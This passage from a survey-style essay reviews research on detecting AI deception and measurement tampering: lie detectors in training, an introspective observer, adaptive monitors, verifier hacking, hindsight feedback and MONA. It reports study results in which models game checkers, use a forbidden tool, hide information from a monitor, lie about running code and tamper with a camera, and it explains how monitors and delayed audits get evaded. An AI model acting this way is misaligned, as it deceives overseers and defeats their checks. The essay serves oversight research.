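*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fairly simple methods could get this information out of language models. In measurement tampering, several measurements indicate that a task succeeded when it did not.

One of the four datasets turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. A list represents the vault, and code written for a robber and a protector changes its contents. Three measurements check the hardest item, the shiniest item, and whether the list's printed description includes a diamond. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements are still positive, for example because a hard rock satisfies one check and code has altered the other two.

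Another dataset contains programs that may pass their tests without being correct. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one instead will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The remaining datasets use stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive an auditor, and texts that a model edits according to a list of rules.

Each dataset includes trusted examples, which are simple enough that their measurements are known to be right, and untrusted examples, whose measurements may be wrong. The detectors are never given the correct answers for the untrusted examples. In the vault dataset, a fifth of the untrusted training examples with three positive measurements were fakes.

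The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, including the false ones, and then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity. One method uses cases where the measurements disagree. If the list contains something as hard as a diamond but its description mentions no diamond, something like tampering has probably occurred. A classifier can learn what such cases look like inside the model, then search for the same signs where all the measurements agree. Extra sensors therefore have a second use, because tampering that affects only some of them can help researchers detect tampering that affects all of them.

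The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a real success above a fake when given one of each, so guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the correct answers.

- On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to the classifier trained on the correct answers.
- On the stories, looking for signs of tampering worked best but remained far below that classifier, which was almost perfect. Some detectors trained on trusted examples ranked fakes above real successes more often than not.
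- On the edited texts, the same method clearly beat the baselines but again fell well short.
- On the test-passing programs, no method came close, and the baselines did better than the new methods.

The model for the last dataset was also poor at predicting which tests a program would pass. It probably had little information about why a wrong program passed, so there was little for a detector to find. Asking a model what it knows can't close a blind spot if the model also lacks the missing information.

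These detectors had an easier task than real ones would, because the researchers constructed the fakes and never rewarded a model for tampering. The task may have been harder in one respect, because the texts and test-passing programs contained no failed attempts that left strong evidence of tampering, an absence Roger and colleagues consider unrealistic. The ranking score also doesn't show how much tampering a detector would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

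### Lie detectors in the hands of reviewers

A developer could use a detector like this to decide which answers people should check more carefully, as in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment. Suppose a company has a few expensive reviewers who recognize lies and many cheap ones who prefer a lie if they don't notice it. The expensive reviewers label a small sample (5% of the examples in the experiment), and the company trains the detector on it. The company then uses the detector to send suspicious answers to the expensive reviewers, while the cheap reviewers' ratings of the other answers go straight into training.

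The evasive models that GRPO produced with weak detectors were still distinguishable from honest ones. Almost all their answers scored below the detector's alarm threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught them, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave found that, at the same detection rate, models generally deceived more when the reward model had learned the exact points for each answer. Undetected lies earned the most points, so a more accurate reward model encouraged lying more.

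That raises a worry about larger models, which need fewer examples to learn and so might learn sooner that undetected lies are rewarded. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and a second family, Qwen. They kept roughly constant how far each model could move from its starting version.

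With a detector that caught 99% of the original lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. As feared, larger reward models were better at preferring undetected lies when the detector was weaker, but larger models were also more honest before reinforcement learning began, which offset this. The trend was clear only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and limited resources allowed only a few runs with the largest model.

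To compare models fairly, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured the 14% rate of undetected deception with the detector at one fixed setting. That setting differed from the ones they used in training, so the figure doesn't mean that one answer in seven got past a detector that catches 99% of lies. Even so, training with a detector that caught nearly all old lies did not make the model honest nearly all the time.

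The detector also needs training data that resembles the answers it will classify. With such data, it caught 90% of lies and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful answers from all but the smallest models. When trained on a different dataset, it wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are lies and the detector catches 45 of them. About 61% of the flagged answers are lies if the false-alarm rate is 3%, but only 14% are if it is 30%, so the expensive reviewers would spend most of their time on honest answers.

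A cheaper version skips those reviewers and penalizes every flagged answer, truthful or not. It led to about as much undetected deception as the original version, roughly 10% to 20% with good detectors. So a detector may be useful in training even if no one checks the answers it flags.

All the lies in both studies contradict information given to the model in the conversation. Neither study included models that reason at length before answering, or lies about facts hidden from everyone but the model.

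### An observer that shares the model's weights

A lie detector only produces a number. Asking the model what it did and why would be more useful, but a model that misled someone may repeat the misleading claim when questioned. In one example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an assistant claimed to have run code it had not run, and stuck to the claim when the user asked about it.

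The researchers added an "observer" to the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. This separate role answers questions about the assistant in the third person. It uses the same weights and has access to the computation behind the assistant's answers. When asked about the code, the observer correctly reported that the assistant had not run it.

To train the observer, the researchers needed questions whose answers they could verify. For some, they sampled several replies from the assistant and asked the observer to predict what they would be like. For others, they secretly instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and asked the observer to explain the resulting behavior without seeing the instruction. The observer wasn't rewarded for pleasing a user, so it had no incentive to defend the assistant.

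They then tested it on kinds of misbehavior that were not in its training, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. The scores below are averages, and again 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Translate the assistant's internal activity into words | 0.796 |
| Have a more capable model read the conversation | 0.828 |
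| Train the assistant to be more honest, then ask it | 0.864 |
| Ask the observer | 0.907 |

Two larger models given the same training as the observer, but without the assistant's weights, scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that the observer used information from inside the model and had not merely learned from good examples. But when the observer reasoned before answering, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as an outside model that read the conversation and reasoned about it.

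Training the observer also changed the assistant. Asking the assistant directly now scored 0.892, almost as high as asking the observer. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant had become better at describing itself or whether its misbehavior had become easier to see.

The observer comes close to what Christiano and colleagues wanted from an honest reporter, but it has the same problem with generalization. Researchers could check every answer it learned from, and the paper doesn't establish whether it learned to report what the assistant represents or only to predict what the assistant does. The tests also had known answers, so they can't show how the observer would answer questions about tampering that nobody can verify. They covered only one model, and the set of cheating examples had only 40 items.

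### A monitor that keeps learning

An AI can learn to evade a detector that doesn't change. Li and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which a monitor keeps an agent from benefiting from deception. They also trained such a monitor alongside an agent, rewarding the monitor for accusations that a separate verifier confirmed.

In one test, agents answered questions by searching for information. They also had a tool that supplied the correct answer, but they were forbidden to use it. Before training, they used it on fewer than 1% of questions. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, they used it on nearly all of them.

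Li and colleagues started from these cheating agents and tried different monitors. The table shows how often the agents still used the forbidden tool and how often they found the right answer without it.

| Agent | Fixed monitor: used the tool | Adaptive monitor: used the tool | Adaptive monitor: right answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 0% | 46.8% |
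| Qwen3-8B | 37.0% | 0% | 47.4% |

With a fixed monitor, cheating first declined and then rose sharply. The monitor caught the obvious cases, but once the agent found a form of cheating that the monitor missed, training reinforced it until it dominated. The adaptive monitor could learn to recognize the new form too.

The adaptive monitor reduced deception less completely in a role-playing test where agents had to admit a mistake or a hidden motive. Deception fell from at least 69% before any of this training to between 6% and 9%. When Li and colleagues stopped the same kind of monitor from learning, deception ranged from 22% to 97%. A monitor with 3 billion parameters could also supervise an agent with 8 billion, although it learned more slowly.

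The monitor depends heavily on its verifier. In the final design, the verifier first checks that any evidence the monitor quotes appears in the record, then judges whether it supports the accusation. Without the quotation check, the verifier approved about half of the false accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time.

This is good evidence for updating a monitor as the agent it watches changes. But the agent's use of the tool was in the record, and the monitor had to adapt only to new excuses for it. A monitor can't learn to detect an action that left no record unless something else, such as another sensor, provides evidence of it.

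### Using a check without using it up

It is hard to use the same detector both to shape a model's training and to check the result independently. Once a model has trained against a detector, a low alarm rate could mean that the model has become honest or that it has learned to deceive in ways the detector misses.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, sometimes states a plan to cheat, which makes it valuable to overseers. But according to work that Hollinsworth and colleagues review, penalizing such plans leads models to obscure their reasoning. They report a similar problem when developers put a lie detector directly into the reward, although keeping the model close enough to its starting version can prevent it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against training an assistant on its observer's reports for the same reason.

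Refusing to train on any detector also has a drawback, because then nothing corrects the ratings that reward deception. As a compromise, Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector to label training data only if it catches more than 90% of lies and the model stays close to an honest starting version. They also recommend keeping another monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. Li and colleagues accept that their monitor is part of training, but they also measured results in other ways, such as counting how often agents used the forbidden tool.

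Like OpenAI's separate code reviewer, the reserved monitor is less independent if it resembles the one used in training. It also becomes less useful each time a developer responds to an alarm by just retraining the model. Suppose the monitor catches a deceptive model 80% of the time, and the developer retrains after every alarm. If every new version is deceptive and each has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will pass. The developer would do better to find out what in training rewarded the deception and fix it, because that changes what the next version learns. Retraining until the alarm stops mostly selects for a model that doesn't set it off.

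## Does waiting for real outcomes remove the reward for appearances?

A monitor judges an AI's work from the record the AI leaves, but a developer could instead wait to see how the work turns out. By then, a buyer has unpacked the product, a broken program has crashed, or a Ponzi scheme like the one in Christiano's 2021 story has run out of money. If developers score a system only on what people eventually find, a fake that looks good for a week may earn no reward.

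### Outcomes that settle the matter

If a proof-checking program accepts a formal proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, however clumsy the proof looks. If a model gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, the count shows whether the candidate won. But a factory's next quarterly report is only a later observation, and an AI that could falsify one report may be able to falsify the next.

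*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, ranks programs that check a result mechanically above AI models that judge it. It describes a "reliability cliff", where verdicts agree with the truth much less often once a program can no longer check the result. Waiting doesn't necessarily help, because someone can use a piece of software for a year without learning that it has a security hole.

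The AI must also be unable to cause the outcome by improper means. For example, an agent that predicts a website will go down could attack the website to make its prediction come true.

### Forecasts and checked answers

Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. If an event has a true chance $p$ and the model says $r$, its average score is

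$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)\,r^2$$

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is lowest when the reported probability $r$ equals the true probability $p$. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 95% scores 0.27. A human rater might prefer the more confident forecast, but the Brier score penalizes it.

Models do learn from such scores. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) had two models write different forecasts for the same questions, then trained them to prefer whichever came closer to what happened. They became 7% to 10% more accurate than both the original models and models trained on random outcomes, so extra practice doesn't explain the gain. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% and halved the gap between its stated probabilities and how often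 events happened. The trained model then outperformed one seven times its size.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket to train an agent that looks for its own evidence. On 265 questions, the agent scored 0.002 points better than Claude Opus 4.5 on a version of the Brier score, at about 5% of the cost. That lead is too small to show that it forecasts better.

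Developers don't have to wait for outcomes if they train on past questions, but the answers may already be online, so Afifi and colleagues had to filter out anything published after each question's cutoff date. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by training agents on live questions whose answers don't exist yet.

Developers can score a model's forecasts against past events only because the forecasts don't change those events. An election, for example, would have had the same result whatever the model predicted. But nobody can look up how a factory would have performed with a design that was never built, so developers can't score most of an agent's work this way. These studies also measured accuracy, not honesty, and the forecasts were about events in the world rather than the model's own work.

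In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer immediately, but the check has to be right. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) had small models explain the decisions of rules written as code, so the researchers could check every explanation exactly. They also trained models with deliberately degraded checkers. In every repeat, models trained with one overgenerous checker did worse on the exact check than models trained with the exact checker, and most of these differences were statistically significant. Models exploited a second overgenerous checker even more. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's score from a faulty checker rose while its correctness fell, until a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

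Developers can correct for a checker's random mistakes if they know how often it makes them, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows. Suppose a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones. To make right answers average 1 point and wrong ones 0, developers can give 1.29 points for a pass and deduct 0.14 for a fail. But this correction also increases the reward for a trick that always passes, which then gets 1.29 points each time, more than an honest right answer averages.

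Some training also rewards unchecked claims. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when a model learns to bluff in training if it is rewarded for claiming, without proof, that a program is correct, whether or not the claim is true.

### Showing raters the consequences

Most advice can't be checked exactly, and its consequences may take months to appear. *RLHS* therefore simulates the consequences and shows them to raters before they rate the advice.

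In its main experiment, an assistant helps a simulated shopper choose among three products. The assistant can see a table of features that the shopper can't. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper compares two conversations as soon as they end and picks the better one. With hindsight, the shopper first decides what to buy, and a language model simulates the result, such as whether a television has the resolution the shopper needed. The shopper chooses between the conversations only after seeing this result.

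The researchers scored both the usefulness of the advice and shoppers' satisfaction from −1 to 1. For usefulness, buying nothing scores 0, buying an unsuitable product scores −1, and buying a suitable one scores up to 1, depending on the price. Training Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback brought satisfaction to 0.97 and usefulness to −0.71. At least 71% of shoppers must have bought something unsuitable, and would have done better to buy nothing. Training on simulated hindsight instead brought satisfaction to 0.41 and usefulness to 0.18.

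The researchers then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Participants rated the assistant before and after they learned whether their purchase met their needs.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
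| True usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

Participants first rated the assistants almost the same, so they couldn't yet tell which one had served them badly. This is good evidence that even a short look ahead can remove much of the reward for a false claim.

The simulation does not have to be very accurate. Usefulness was still 0.12 when a smaller model simulated the outcomes. *RLHS* explains that what the assistant says can distort a rater's own forecast, whereas the simulator doesn't have to see the conversation, so its errors need not depend on the assistant's claims. But the assistant still influences what people buy. If the simulator consistently overrates one brand, training could teach the assistant to recommend that brand.

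How far ahead the rater looks also matters. *RLHS* proves that judging two policies after $N$ steps of hindsight misstates the difference between them by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If a step is a day and $\gamma = 0.99$, the rater could miss up to 73% of what is at stake after 30 days of hindsight, 40% after 90 days, and 2.5% after a year. The error shrinks only because the theorem treats later consequences as less important. It offers no such guarantee to someone who cares just as much about a loss ten years from now.

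### When exposure comes late

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. As in the earlier cost-and-detection model, a fake earns 1 point now and admitting failure earns 0. With probability $q$, the fake comes to light after $T$ days and costs the AI $1+k$ points. Each day of delay multiplies that cost by 0.99, so a fake is worth

$$1 - q\,(1+k)\times 0.99^{T}$$

Let $q = 0.8$ and $k = 1$.

| Days until exposure | Discounted expected cost | Value of the fake |
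|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.18 | −0.18 |
| 90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 365 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Faking earns less than admitting failure when the delay is 30 days, but it earns more once the delay passes about 47 days, even though four in five fakes are still discovered. A heavier penalty can compensate for the delay, but the penalty $k$ has to exceed 2.1 at 90 days and 48 at a year.

A developer could choose not to discount, or could withhold all reward until the outcome is known. But the 1% daily discount can also represent risks the developer doesn't control, such as somebody losing the records, ending the project, or replacing the model before the fake is discovered.

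Waiting also slows training. If every verdict takes 90 days, a developer gets about four rounds of correction a year, and each verdict applies to an older version of the system. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that even simple agents can go wrong when feedback doesn't keep up with their behavior. Large projects also produce few outcomes to learn from. An agent that spends a year designing one factory produces a single result.

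The final outcome may not show what went wrong. As *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, common methods that score only the final outcome give every action in an attempt the same credit. If an agent takes 200 steps and falsifies a log in one, a bad outcome discourages all 200 equally, and a good outcome reinforces the falsification along with the honest work. Researchers are developing ways to score individual steps, but some of these also base their scores on the final outcome.

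Some outcomes never become known. In the *RLHS* study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so if an assistant had talked them out of a good purchase, they would not have found out. Other outcomes become known only after the damage is done. A penalty can change the next version of a system that leaked a company's data, but it can't make the data private again. A penalty is also useless if the AI has by then prevented people from retraining it, as happens at the end of Christiano's 2021 story.

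Finally, the chance of exposure can fall during training, because exposed fakes are penalized while the longest-lasting ones are still rewarded. In the example above, with a 30-day delay, faking becomes worthwhile again once fewer than 68% of fakes are exposed. An auditor who checks everything after 90 days gives the AI a reason to produce work that holds up until then, even if it fails soon after.

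### Rewarding foresight instead of results

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead propose keeping later outcomes out of the reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Leaving out discounting, it trains the action at step $i$ to increase

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

MONA trains the same action to increase only

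$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

The researchers tested this on a small simulated grid. An agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in two and score twice. Ordinary training rewards the agent for blocking the camera because that leads to more points. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns a reward only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea, so the overseer doesn't have to notice the tampering or punish it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that the agent tampered 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA, which produced the intended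 behavior 99.9% of the time.

Two other experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned points for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same scores but didn't reward the model's test-writing for the program's later success. Its programs scored lower than those from ordinary training on the model's own tests, but higher on a separate set of good tests.

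In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model still scored almost perfectly. In one example, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that difference in tone to decide. With MONA, it scored about 70%, the most it could get without using nationality.

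The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still hid the information, so the penalty wasn't needed to produce the concealment. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes, scoring each rewritten application by the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The hidden code returned, because it led to decisions that scored well. The researchers expect a similar problem if the overseer relies on a prediction market, since traders might notice the code and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that anything is wrong. They cite this kind of failure in arguing against hindsight feedback for future systems that far exceed human abilities.

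### What MONA gives up

An overseer can only reward actions they expect to help. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts thought was a blunder until it proved brilliant. MONA would probably never have learned that move. They prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert when the approval accurately reflects what would happen if the expert took over after each action, but real overseers make mistakes.

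Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with one learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never tampered, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and an agent that rarely succeeds has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe or that it has to be this weak.

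MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, because an agent trained this way still gains by making its current step look as good as possible. In *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their agent sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. A shopping assistant can falsely claim in one sentence that a television has a certain feature, so MONA wouldn't remove the incentive to do so.

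### When to wait for the outcome

Hindsight is the better choice for that shopping assistant because the lie takes one step, the buyer soon learns the truth, the assistant can't change what is in the box, and the buyer can return the product. For the same reasons, it is better to score forecasts on what happens and mathematical answers with an exact checker. Using MONA in these cases would discard useful information for little benefit.

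MONA makes more sense than waiting for outcomes when an agent works for weeks and has access to the logs, sensors or auditors that will be used to check its work, particularly if a mistake could be irreversible. Such an agent can make later outcomes look better than they are. But MONA requires an overseer who can judge each step, and this becomes harder as steps get larger or more technical. If the overseer can't judge the steps and the agent can influence the reported outcomes, neither method removes the reward for faking.

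In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought monitoring would catch most reward hacking and developers could then fix it. During the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents worked on altering their records, which makes that advice less convincing for agents with similar access.

Developers who use MONA can train the agent on the overseer's predictions of how well each step will work out, and keep real outcomes as a separate test. If a project that everyone approved of later failed, the developers would see which steps the overseer misjudged, and training wouldn't have taught the agent to influence the test.
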